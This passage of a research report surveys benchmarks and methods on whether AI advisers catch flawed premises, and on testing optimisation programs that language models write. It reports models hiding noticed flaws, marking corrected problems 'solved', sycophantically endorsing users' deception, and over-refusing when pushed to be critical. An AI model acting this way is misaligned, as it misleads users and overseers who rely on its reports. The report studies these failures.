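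- A new statement contradicts something that follows from the others, so the model has to work out the conflict.
- The problem comes with a partly finished solution that contains a mistake, and the model has to continue it.
- The problem comes with a faulty solution, followed by a related question that doesn't concern the mistake.

There are 100 problems for each type of error at each level, or 1,200 in all. The researchers tested 15 models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they were run both with and without reasoning. Each model received every flawed problem once with no warning and once with an instruction to check the premises. The table covers six of the 15.

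| Model | Flagged the flaw unprompted | Flagged it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini was the second-best of the 15 models at finding flaws on request and the worst at mentioning them unasked. A test that told models to look for errors would have ranked it near the top, but it would almost never have told an unsuspecting user that the problem was flawed.

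Models were best at noticing direct contradictions and worst at noticing mistakes in a solution they had to continue. Problem difficulty also affected how well they did. Overall, DeepSeek-V3 flagged flawed premises unprompted more often than any other model, but its rate fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

The benchmark included the instruction to check only with flawed problems, so the higher rates in the last column may have come with more false alarms. Checking may also help less with the questions people actually ask. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and some of those questions rest on a false assumption. When asked directly how sound each question was, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, gave the sound ones an average of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84. The confidence of the five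 models tested was hardly better than chance at separating the two kinds of question, so a confident answer is little evidence that the question was sound.

### What newer models miss

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models on advice rather than maths, using 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. Each request came with some of the user's history and a list of items, and the model had to rely on that information. Eleven models received the requests with no warning that they were flawed, and on average they flagged 51.5% of the flaws. GPT-5.5 flagged 59.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, flagged 19.1%.

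| Type of flaw | Example | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | Wants a weight bench for "heavy lifting" but gives no weight | 10.0% |
| The request contradicts itself or the records | Wants a pocket-sized item that can hold a half-gallon water jug | 62.9% |
| The records can't settle it | Wants an article that takes under three minutes to read, but the list has no reading times | 76.8% |
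| The adviser can't or shouldn't do it | Wants the adviser to put a bike light in a shopping cart | 67.2% |

Models did far worse on missing information than on any other category, and it is also the category closest to the household that never mentioned its savings. A contradiction or an unavailable fact makes a question hard to answer, but a model can still answer when a detail is missing, for example by recommending a bench without knowing how much weight it has to hold.

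Some of these misses are debatable. The original request for a bench required a weight limit of at least 500 pounds, and the flawed version removed that figure. One of the two available benches has a listed limit of 600 pounds, and the other has none listed. A sensible shop assistant might recommend the first, but the benchmark would count that as a failure. Other cases are clearer, such as a user who asks for a book in the format he usually prefers when nothing in his history shows what that is.

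To test whether the models were sceptical of everything, Chen and colleagues also gave them 400 sound requests, each paired with a flawed version. The 11 models wrongly objected in 24 of 4,400 answers, or 0.55%, while they caught 49.45% of the flaws in the paired versions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model that runs on the user's device. It declined only 0.7% of sound questions but invented an answer to 69.1% of those with a false premise.

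These models raised so few false alarms that they could probably challenge more requests before users found them tiresome. When the researchers removed details irrelevant to the flaw, the models' average score for finding, explaining and handling it rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1.

### Are stronger models better at it?

On RPCBench, the nine models released since the Llama 3.1 series flagged between 53.8% and 60.0% of the flaws, compared with 19.1% and 22.7% for the two Llama models. Newer models did much better than older ones, but among the newer ones, greater capability made little difference. Qwen3.5-35B flagged 56.5%, and a model from the same family with 11 times as many parameters flagged 59.0%. The models' shared weakness on requests with missing information explains part of this clustering. These requests make up 28% of the benchmark, so a model that caught 10% of them and every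 other flaw would score only about 75%.

The same models can score far apart on another test, BullshitBench, whose 100 questions use real technical terms but make no sense. Arena, a company that ranks language models, published the results.

| Model | Flaws flagged on RPCBench | Clear rejections on BullshitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 37% |

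Successive Claude models improved greatly on the nonsense questions, while the scores of Google's models rose from 15% to 48% and then fell to 37%. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to reject nonsense and that size or reasoning alone doesn't produce this ability. But the score counts only answers that reject the question outright, and answers that point out a problem and then try to help go into a separate category. ashitaorbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a self-published critique, objects that the benchmark therefore mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of responding to it. Part of Claude's lead may come from its style of response.

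The newest models do very well when a flaw makes a problem physically impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. The two versions in each pair differ in one figure or assumption, which makes one of them impossible. For example, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads must lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres, but in the flawed version a gauge shows it has moved down by 2.84 millimetres. Models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and weren't warned that some were flawed.

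GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Models that were better at solving sound problems weren't always better at rejecting flawed ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate sound problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed ones. Sonnet 5 often ran the right check but drew the wrong conclusion. In the beam problem, for example, it took the faulty gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

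Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 flawed problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model corrected the problem, solved the corrected version and marked the original "solved". Fable 5.1, for instance, wrote that a gauge was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it and solved for a beam with its end in the air. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the faulty gauge, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 cases, the explanation appeared only in the prose.

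These results are better than RPCBench's, but the tasks differ in ways that favour the models. The option "cannot solve" is a hint that a problem may have no solution. A model can also find a physical contradiction by doing the calculation it would do anyway, but it cannot calculate how much someone plans to lift. The same three models did worse on 20 simpler mechanics pairs, where they failed to reject 23 of 60 flawed problems and mentioned the flaw in only 11 of those 23 replies.

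### Does more reasoning help?

Related research measures abstention, or declining to give a definite answer. Abstention is broader than premise critique because a model can abstain by saying it doesn't know, asking for more information or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often they abstained. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning were more accurate on answerable questions than the models they were built from, but the training lowered abstention by an average of 24%, even in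 maths and science.

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, declined to answer 46.9% of them, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 declined 16.5%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost three times as much about these problems as about the complete ones. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it wrote for several minutes and answered 2.

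Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had the highest rate in the same test, at 55.7%. On PCBench, the largest Qwen3 model flagged 35.3% of flaws with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off. All of these models are now old, and the recent engineering results suggest that developers have since fixed much of the problem, at least for flaws that a calculation can reveal.

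The length of a model's reasoning matters too. For the seven RPCBench models whose reasoning was available, the researchers sorted each model's answers into ten groups, from the shortest reasoning to the longest. Detection rose from 56.0% in the first group to 62.9% in the seventh, then dropped to 38.9% in the last. Hard requests may cause both long reasoning and missed flaws, so the researchers adjusted for model, type of flaw, dataset and input length. After this adjustment, detection rose with reasoning length and then levelled off. But the share of answers that found the flaw, explained it correctly and handled it well still fell, from about 50% when reasoning was fairly short to 23% when it was very long.

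### Flaws that never reach the answer

Sometimes a model notices a flaw while reasoning but doesn't mention it in its answer. In one PCBench problem, Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount as 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 returned to this contradiction repeatedly in its reasoning. It then added 182 yards for Mariah to the 182 her grandmother used and answered 364, without telling the user that the figures conflicted. Using 91 yards for Mariah would have given a total of 273.

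Chen and colleagues found that when a model's reasoning identified a flaw in a request, the final answer left it out 26.9% of the time. When the reasoning identified missing information, the final answer left that out 73.2% of the time. Based on their counts, the models noticed what was missing in about 41% of the requests with missing information but told the user in only about 11%. Much of the failure on vague requests therefore comes from models not mentioning gaps they noticed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't.

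### Why a model may stay silent

One reason AI advisers can miss a false premise is that people normally accept what the other person in a conversation takes for granted. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported statement to each of a set of maths problems. In one problem, Jones has 14 items and no price is mentioned. When told to suppose that Jones was born in Ohio and then asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When told to suppose that Jones sold each item for 3 dollars, it answered 42. The original problem supported neither statement, but only the price could be used in a calculation.

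Usable statements lowered the rate of objections by 8 to 30 percentage points across four models with up to 26 billion parameters. Madiraju notes that 42 is a legitimate answer if the user is entitled to set the price, and the models had no instructions to reject new facts. Accepting a supplied figure is more dangerous when it comes from a search result or another AI system. The flood town's mistaken probability of 0.05 is also usable, and an adviser would have no obvious reason to question it.

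Training can also reward a model for not pointing out flaws in a question. Suppose a model judges that a question has a 30% chance of being flawed, and that it would answer correctly 60% of the time if the question were sound. The table shows the model's expected score under three marking schemes, all of which give 0 for objecting to a sound question.

| Marking | Answer anyway | Object |
|---|---|---|
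| 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else | 0.42 | 0 |
| Also 1 for objecting to a flawed question | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Also −1 for answering a flawed question | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Under the first two schemes, the model scores higher by answering than by objecting. It learns to object only if the marking also penalises it for answering a flawed question, or if it is more certain that the question is flawed.

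Kirichenko and colleagues tracked how often a model called Tülu 3 abstained from answering at each stage of its training. In the first two stages, the model learned from example answers and then from people's preferences. It came to abstain more on most kinds of question, but less on questions that left out necessary context. The last stage rewarded it for answers that a program could verify as correct, and abstention fell. The researchers suspect that such rewards bias models towards definite answers. Li and colleagues, who built PCBench, make a similar suggestion about training that favours completing the task over criticising it, but they didn't test it.

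A third reason is sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Yang and Wang cite research in which models complied with illogical requests even though they had the information to identify the errors. Some of those models refused more often when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues released in 2025, is the main study of how such agreement affects people who ask for advice. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who received affirming advice became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated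 the affirming answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments measured people's beliefs and intentions, which may not match what they later did. The ratings are a problem either way, because developers use such ratings to train models. In a quarrel, the adviser has only one person's account. If a man asks how to make his sister apologise when he was at fault, an adviser that affirms his view leaves his false premise unchallenged and makes him more confident in it.

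### How much should an adviser challenge?

The benchmarks cover flaws that can be checked against an answer key. Important decisions often have a subtler problem, such as a choice presented as yes or no when there are other options. In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, looked at how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handled such questions.

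The note describes four invented scenarios. In one, the head of an AI company must decide whether to pause development, because the safety team has seen worrying behaviour in its latest model and rivals are rumoured to be close behind. The author wanted an adviser to suggest options between pausing and continuing, question the rumours about rivals and ask whether one person should make this decision alone. The assistants mostly supplied a detailed strategic analysis and seldom challenged the executive's approach to the decision. They did better in other scenarios. A couple mentioned the public benefit of a pandemic bill when asked which health bills a senator should support, though only in passing.

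The note is weak evidence about how assistants behave in general. Its author spent a couple of days on the work and calls the conclusions very tentative. The author also wrote the questions and decided what a good answer would be, and the note contains no scores. It is consistent with RPCBench's finding that models rarely object to missing information, but it can't show how common the problem is.

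The note also warns that unwanted or frequent challenges could annoy users, and that raising moral considerations can seem preachy. Under its draft guidelines, an AI adviser should therefore question the framing when a decision is unusually consequential and the user's view of it seems narrow. If the question is clear and the adviser has enough context, it should answer.

A simple calculation suggests that whether an adviser should question a premise depends on the stakes. Suppose that one in 100 councils that ask about building a wall would be 1 million better off with sandbags, and would switch if an adviser mentioned them. Mentioning sandbags to every council would then save an average of 10,000 per request, which easily justifies an extra sentence. If the question were about a restaurant and the wrong choice cost 20, the average saving at the same one-in-100 rate would be 0.20, and most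 people would rather just have the answer.

Making models more critical can have other drawbacks. Yang and Wang retested four models from one company, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three of the four solved fewer sound ones. When Madiraju told a small model to decide whether to answer, ask or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it became worse at rejecting contradictory questions. But a prompt that described when to abstain helped the models in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests without causing many more needless refusals. The drawbacks seem to depend on the model and the wording of the instruction.

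Users' reactions are an unreliable guide to how much an AI adviser should challenge them. Forethought advises holding back a challenge that would frustrate the user, but also suggests asking whether the user would be grateful for it "either now or in hindsight". These two tests can conflict. Cheng's participants preferred the advice that left them less willing to make peace, so an adviser that avoided frustrating them would have withheld a challenge they needed. A rating collected straight after the answer measures only the user's immediate reaction. To measure gratitude in hindsight, a developer would have to ask again after the user had lived with the decision.

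## How can a specification be tested before anyone acts on the advice?

AI advisers often fail to mention a faulty premise, so users may have to find it themselves. They can work out how much each input would have to change to alter the advice. If the adviser has written an optimisation program, users can also check whether the program behaves as its description requires.

### How wrong would an input have to be?

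Break-even analysis finds the value of an input at which the recommendation changes. If *p* is the probability of a flood, the flood town's expected costs in millions are 20*p* for doing nothing, 1 + 10*p* for sandbags and 4 for the wall. Doing nothing and sandbags cost the same at *p* = 0.1, and sandbags and the wall cost the same at *p* = 0.3. Sandbags are cheapest anywhere between those values, whether the probability is 0.17 or 0.22, so the town only needs to know whether the probability could be outside that range.

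The same calculation works for the other inputs.

| Input | Figure used | Sandbags stay cheapest if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.2 | Between 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Damage from a flood | 20 million | Between 10 and 30 million |
| Share of damage that sandbags prevent | 50% | More than 25% |
| Price of sandbags | 1 million | Less than 2 million |
| Price of the wall | 4 million | More than 3 million |

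Each range assumes that the other figures are correct. A probability of 0.12 and damage of 15 million are both within their ranges, but together they make doing nothing cheaper than sandbags (1.8 million versus 1.9 million).

Break-even analysis can also expose a faulty input. An adviser working from the town's damaged archive estimates the probability of a flood at 0.05 and recommends doing nothing. The analysis shows that the advice would change if the probability were 0.1. The town can therefore ask its archivist whether half the floods could be missing from the records, which is easier to answer than whether 0.05 is correct.

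### What better data are worth

If the town knew for certain whether a flood was coming, early enough to build the wall, it would spend 4 million only when one was coming, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 million. Without that knowledge, its best choice has an expected cost of 3 million. The difference of 2.2 million is the value of perfect information, which is the most any forecast could be worth to the town.

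Real forecasts are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming. When it predicts a flood, the probability of a flood rises to 0.5 and the town should build the wall. When it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.06 and the town should do nothing. The expected cost is then 2.08 million, so the forecast is worth 0.92 million.

Better records would improve the town's estimate of the probability, but they wouldn't show whether a flood was coming this season. If the probability were equally likely to be 0.05, 0.2 or 0.35, finding out which would save an average of 0.33 million. If the town were already sure the probability was between 0.1 and 0.3, a more precise estimate would be worth nothing for this decision, because the town would buy sandbags anyway.

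These calculations rely on the specification that the town is trying to test, so an error in the data can make better data look less valuable than they are. An adviser that uses a probability of 0.05 will calculate that perfect information is worth only 0.8 million. But repairing the archive would lead the town to buy sandbags instead of doing nothing, which would save it 1 million.

Neither method can reveal an option that nobody listed. The warning system has an expected cost of 0.5 + 8*p*, which is lower than the cost of sandbags at every probability. Once the town lists it, sandbags are never the best choice, although they seemed best over a wide range in the analysis of three options.

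A harm that nobody counted can make the analysis falsely reassuring. Suppose an adviser counts only 40% of the damage from a flood, or 8 million, and finds that doing nothing is cheapest for any flood probability below 0.25. A town that accurately estimates the probability at 0.2 would take this as confirmation that it should do nothing. Varying the damage figure is more useful because it shows that, at a probability of 0.2, doing nothing is cheapest only if a flood does less than 10 million of damage. Someone who knew that the 8 million covered only insured buildings might realise that lost wages and belongings could easily add another 2 million, but she would have to think of those losses herself.

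### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, varies many assumptions at once. It is meant for decisions where people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

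RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle. After the participants describe the decision, analysts run a computer model many times, and each run shows how a proposed plan performs in one plausible future. The analysts then look for groups of futures in which the plan does badly. The participants use these groups to design new options or decide whether a safer plan is worth its cost, and repeat the cycle until they settle on a plan. Analysts may run the model thousands to millions of times, according to a talk by Lempert.

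A small version for the flood town needs only nine futures. For each future, the table shows the regret, in millions, from buying sandbags compared with the best of the three original options.

| Probability of a flood | Damage of 10 million | Damage of 20 million | Damage of 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

The average regret is 0.75 million, but more than half of the total comes from the future in which floods are both frequent and very destructive. The town can now ask what would cause that future, such as new building upstream combined with new houses by the river. It might buy sandbags this year and reserve the land for a wall in case both happen. The town can find this weakness without estimating how likely each future is, but it would need some idea of the likelihood to decide how much to spend on protection.

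The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water supplies in the western states, used robust decision making to address an imbalance between water supply and demand in the Colorado River basin. Lempert (2020) describes a 2012 study in which the parties to the river's water-sharing agreement considered what made the system vulnerable and how they might respond. The method allowed them to do this without first agreeing on a single forecast of the river's flow.

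Robust decision making is more likely than break-even analysis to uncover a missing option, because each round includes a search for new ways to fix the plan's weaknesses. But analysts still choose which assumptions to vary and by how much, and a harm left out of the model will be missing from every run.

### Tests that need no answer key

Someone who has a language model write an optimisation program for a new problem can test the program by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes, even without a known correct answer to compare it with.

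In ReLoop, Lian and colleagues use a language model to list the constraints and costs that the description calls for. The system drastically changes the figure behind each one, such as by cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its value, and runs the program again. If the result changes by less than 5%, the test flags the constraint or cost as probably missing, and a language model tries to repair the program. A change of 5% to 30% counts as unclear and triggers no repair. A larger change counts as a pass, and so does a run that finds no permitted plan.

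Suppose the delivery company wants the plan with the fewest total hours, and no driver may work more than 8 hours. If the test cuts that limit to 0.008 hours, a correct program will report that no plan is possible. A program that omits the limit will still return the 12-hour plan, so the test will flag it.

A correct program's output can also stay the same when an input changes. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, describe a correct program for choosing which depots to open. The best plan left one depot closed, so cutting that depot's capacity made no difference, and the threshold test wrongly flagged the program. They prove that no threshold can rule out such false alarms and still detect missing constraints.

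One test checks whether the result moves in a direction that a correct program would not allow. For example, a larger budget cannot make the best plan worse, because every plan that the smaller budget allows is still available. In an example from Li and Hai, raising the budget from 200 to 401 worsens the result from 3,540 to 3,890, so the program must be wrong.

Several other tests use the same kind of reasoning:

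- Raising a cost cannot make the cheapest plan cheaper.
- Making an activity extremely expensive must give the same result as forbidding it, provided that a plan without it is possible.
- If the objective contains only the costs of meeting requirements, setting every requirement to zero must reduce the total to zero.
- Swapping all the figures for two interchangeable products must leave the result unchanged.

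The warehouse program with a minus sign on its shortage penalty could pass a test that checks only whether changing the penalty changes the total. Checking the direction of the change can reveal the error, because raising the penalty lowers the total whenever there are unfilled orders, which violates the first rule in the list.

### How well the tests work

Li and Hai ran their battery of tests on 326 correct programs and on 6,947 faulty versions, each with one planted error. The battery flagged none of the correct programs, while their reimplementation of ReLoop's threshold test flagged 54.9% of them. The battery detected 56.1% of the core formulation errors, which are the first five in the table.

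| Planted error | Battery, with a reference formulation | Battery, without one | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
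| One figure ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The 56.1% detection rate comes from tests that could use a correct reference formulation to work out which responses to expect. Someone with a new problem has no such reference, and without one the battery detects only about 29% of the five core errors and misses every omitted constraint. For example, a program that ignores the budget passes the direction test because a larger budget leaves its result unchanged, which the test allows.

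The threshold test detects far more errors than the battery without a reference, but its flags are less reliable. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain one of the core errors. At the rates in the table, the threshold test would flag about 15 of them and 44 correct programs, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. The battery without a reference would flag about 6 faulty programs and no correct ones.

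False alarms can do harm if a system acts on them. In one experiment, Li and Hai had a small language model write eight programs for each of 644 simple problems. The most common answer among the eight was right 43.6% of the time. When they removed the programs that failed the threshold test first, this fell to 29.8%. Their version of the test left out ReLoop's repair step and its safeguards, one of which undoes any repair that changes the result by more than 4%.

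The battery's record of no false alarms depends on knowing what each number in the description means. When a language model labeled the numbers as budgets, requirements or costs, the battery flagged 155 of 562 programs that had returned the right final value. About three-quarters of these flags resulted from wrong labels, but 23% were on faulty programs that had reached the right value by accident. A stricter rule for when to trust the labels cut these flags from 155 to 13, but the battery then detected fewer faulty programs.

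Li and Hai also prove that some errors are invisible to tests of this kind:

- **Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number** doesn't change which plan is best, so it does no harm to the choice. It does change the reported total, which could mislead a treasurer who budgets on it.
- **Adding a constraint that never affects any tested case** leaves every result the same. It could still exclude a good plan under conditions that nobody tested.
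- **Using one figure in the wrong units** escapes every test that changes a single figure. If a program treats a price of 5 dollars as 500, raising the price still makes the result worse, as it should. Only swapping that product's figures with those of an interchangeable product can expose the error.

### Checking with a second language model

A second language model can compare the program with the description. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Opt-Verifier* (2026), one model translates the mathematics back into a plain outline, and another compares that outline with one of the original problem. A third model explains the solution in everyday terms, and a fourth looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it.

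Opt-Verifier, which also changes how the first draft is written, solved 64.3% of the problems across five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for a standard prompt. It solved only 45.0% of the industrial problems.

Language models may also reject correct programs. Li and Hai compared several checks on 132 faulty programs and 60 correct ones. The correct programs had already passed Li and Hai's battery, so the battery's false-alarm rate in the table is zero.

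| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Battery of tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| Threshold test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small model | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |

DeepSeek-V4-flash detected nearly twice as many faulty programs as the battery did. Most of the programs it wrongly flagged allowed fractional quantities, although the reference formulations allowed them too. The model's confidence was as high in these verdicts as in its correct ones. Li and Hai suggest using both checks, treating a failure in the battery as proof of an error and a flag from the model as a reason to look more closely.

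The researchers planted the errors in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well a model detects mistakes it would have made itself. Models often make the same mistakes, which could make a second model less useful for checking programs that another model wrote.

Giving the second model a simpler question may help. In *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026), the solver produces concrete cases for a language model to judge. In the paper's example, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but the program mistakenly divides this by 10,000 and limits the stock to 20. The solver generates plans with stocks of 19, 20 and 21. The program forbids a stock of 21, but a model that reads the description can easily recognize that all three should be allowed.

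The same program adds the storage cost to the objective several times. To find this error, the system gives the model all the purchases, sales and stocks, leaving only the total profit to calculate. The model's figure differs from the program's. A person who knows the business but can't read code could answer many of these test questions too.

### Checking with a formal solver

A formal solver can prove whether two versions of a problem allow the same plans and rank them the same way. When *ORSMT* finds that the mathematics and code a language model wrote differ, the solver returns an example, such as a plan that the mathematics allows but the code forbids.

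In one problem, the mathematics required at least as many toy planes as toy boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. Both versions had a best value of 623, which matched the answer key, and the program passed ReLoop's test. The formal solver found the mismatch by producing a plan with one plane and no boats, which the mathematics allowed but the code did not. The mistake didn't affect the best plan with these figures, but it could if prices changed.

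The developers of *ORSMT* also measured how often the other checks flagged pairs of mathematics and code that really differed.

| Check | Mismatched pairs flagged | Matching pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReLoop | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Opt-Verifier | 86.9% | 58.2% |

ReLoop's false-alarm rate here is far below the 54.9% that Li and Hai report for their version. The two studies used different programs and defined errors differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that how well such a test performs depends heavily on how researchers implement it. Opt-Verifier found most mismatches, but it also flagged more than half of the matching pairs. In one case, it flagged a correct plan that cost 34 and proposed an alternative supposedly at the same price, although the alternative's costs added up to 37.

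Formal checking takes longer on large problems. With a ten-second limit, *ORSMT* produced a conclusive result for every problem with one to four constraints, but for only 4 of the 14 problems with at least 1,000.

The mathematics and the code can also agree because they share the same error. One description asked for the cheapest selection of tour packages within two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. The language model omitted both quality standards from the mathematics and the code, so the cheapest plan was to offer no tours, at a cost of zero. Making the mathematics and the code match did not fix the omission. Only a comparison with the original description restored the missing standards, and the correct plan then cost 16,300.

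A formal solver can also make that comparison, but someone must first translate each requirement into logic, and the translation may contain mistakes. *ORSMT* checked 654 pairs against the requirements in their descriptions, and the result was inconclusive for 232 of them.

### When the description is wrong

All these tests check whether an optimisation program matches its description, so a program that matches a wrong description passes. If the flood town's description wrongly gives the probability as 0.05, a correct program will recommend doing nothing, and the town will lose 1 million. The program's results will still move in the right directions, it will pass a second language model's check against the description, and a formal solver can prove that the code matches the mathematics.

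*Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* proposes producing several programs from one description, because no single program can be trusted. This protects against errors in translating the description into a program, but every program for the flood town would still use 0.05.

To test a specification, someone has to compare it with knowledge it doesn't contain. Krentsel and colleagues note that people can often judge a concrete result more easily than state a general rule. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one. A trial run on a few cases could reveal that requirement before any money is spent.

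Robodebt shows how much the choice of test cases matters. The rule was to divide annual pay evenly among the fortnights, so a test of whether the software did this would have found no error. An official who worked through a case with irregular earnings would have seen the rule produce a debt for someone who owed nothing, but a case with steady earnings would not have revealed the problem.

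## Can an adviser be designed to allow for errors in its instructions?

Testing a specification takes effort from the person asking for advice. A designer can instead build an adviser that allows for mistakes in the specification. The adviser could treat the stated objective as evidence of what the person wants, and ask the person when that evidence doesn't settle the choice. The designer could also limit how hard the adviser optimises, so that an error does less damage.

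### Treating the objective as evidence

A designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She writes an objective that works well on the land she has in mind. The robot is then used somewhere with lava, which her objective doesn't cover, and it drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Inverse Reward Design* to argue that a robot should interpret an objective in light of the situations its designer was considering. Alice's robot could then treat her objective as good evidence of what she wants on dirt and grass, but not on lava.

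Their method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the setting they have in mind. The probability that a designer writes a particular objective is proportional to

exp(*β* × *V*),

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour it would produce in that setting, and *β* measures how reliably she chooses well. The robot starts with a prior over possible true objectives and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from what she wrote.

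Suppose the household from the renovation example could give one of two instructions, "spend as much as possible on the house" or "balance the house against savings". The adviser starts with a 50% probability that the household wants a reserve and a 50% probability that it cares only about the house. The household then gives the first instruction. If it had renovations up to 20,000 in mind, both instructions lead to the same 20,000 plan, so either kind of household is equally likely to give either instruction. The adviser therefore learns nothing about whether the household wants a reserve, and both probabilities stay at 50%.

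If the household was also considering the 100,000 renovation on credit, the same instruction is much stronger evidence of what it wants. A household that wants a reserve would get a plan worth −246 from the first instruction and one worth 8 from the second. Such a household would almost never give the first, so the adviser can conclude that the household giving it cares only about the house.

The adviser still has to choose a plan when several objectives remain possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case across a sample of these objectives. This requires a reference point, because the values of a plan under different objectives have no common zero. Of the three they tried, the best was the behaviour that the written objective produces in the original setting, which for the household is the 20,000 plan. The 100,000 plan scores 8 more than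 this if only the house matters and 254 less if savings matter too, so the adviser recommends spending 20,000.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added lava, which covered 5% of each. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no instructions about it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Robots that took the objective literally often entered the lava, while robots using the new method largely avoided it in both versions. The method also worked well when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of the ground and no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the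 target, which led the literal robots into it. The new method had to infer the true objective from behaviour planned on those labels, which made it harder to work out what remained uncertain.

### When the candidates are wrong

A worst-case rule protects the household only if one of the candidate objectives includes savings. Suppose the adviser is unsure whether the household cares more about space or about comfort, and considers no other objective. The 100,000 renovation is best for both, so the adviser recommends it with no apparent doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't expect the method to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true objective.

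The adviser's model of the person can also be wrong. An adviser that wrongly assumes the household had considered borrowing will become almost certain that savings don't matter. It will then have less reason to be careful than an adviser that never tried to infer anything. The 2017 method also treats a designer's mistakes as random, although people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who always forgets running costs will leave them out of every instruction, and an adviser that expects random errors will take this as evidence that she doesn't care about them.

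Even with the right candidates, a system that follows the worst-case rule avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. A robot that has never seen lava or a pot of gold will steer around both.

### When a question is worth asking
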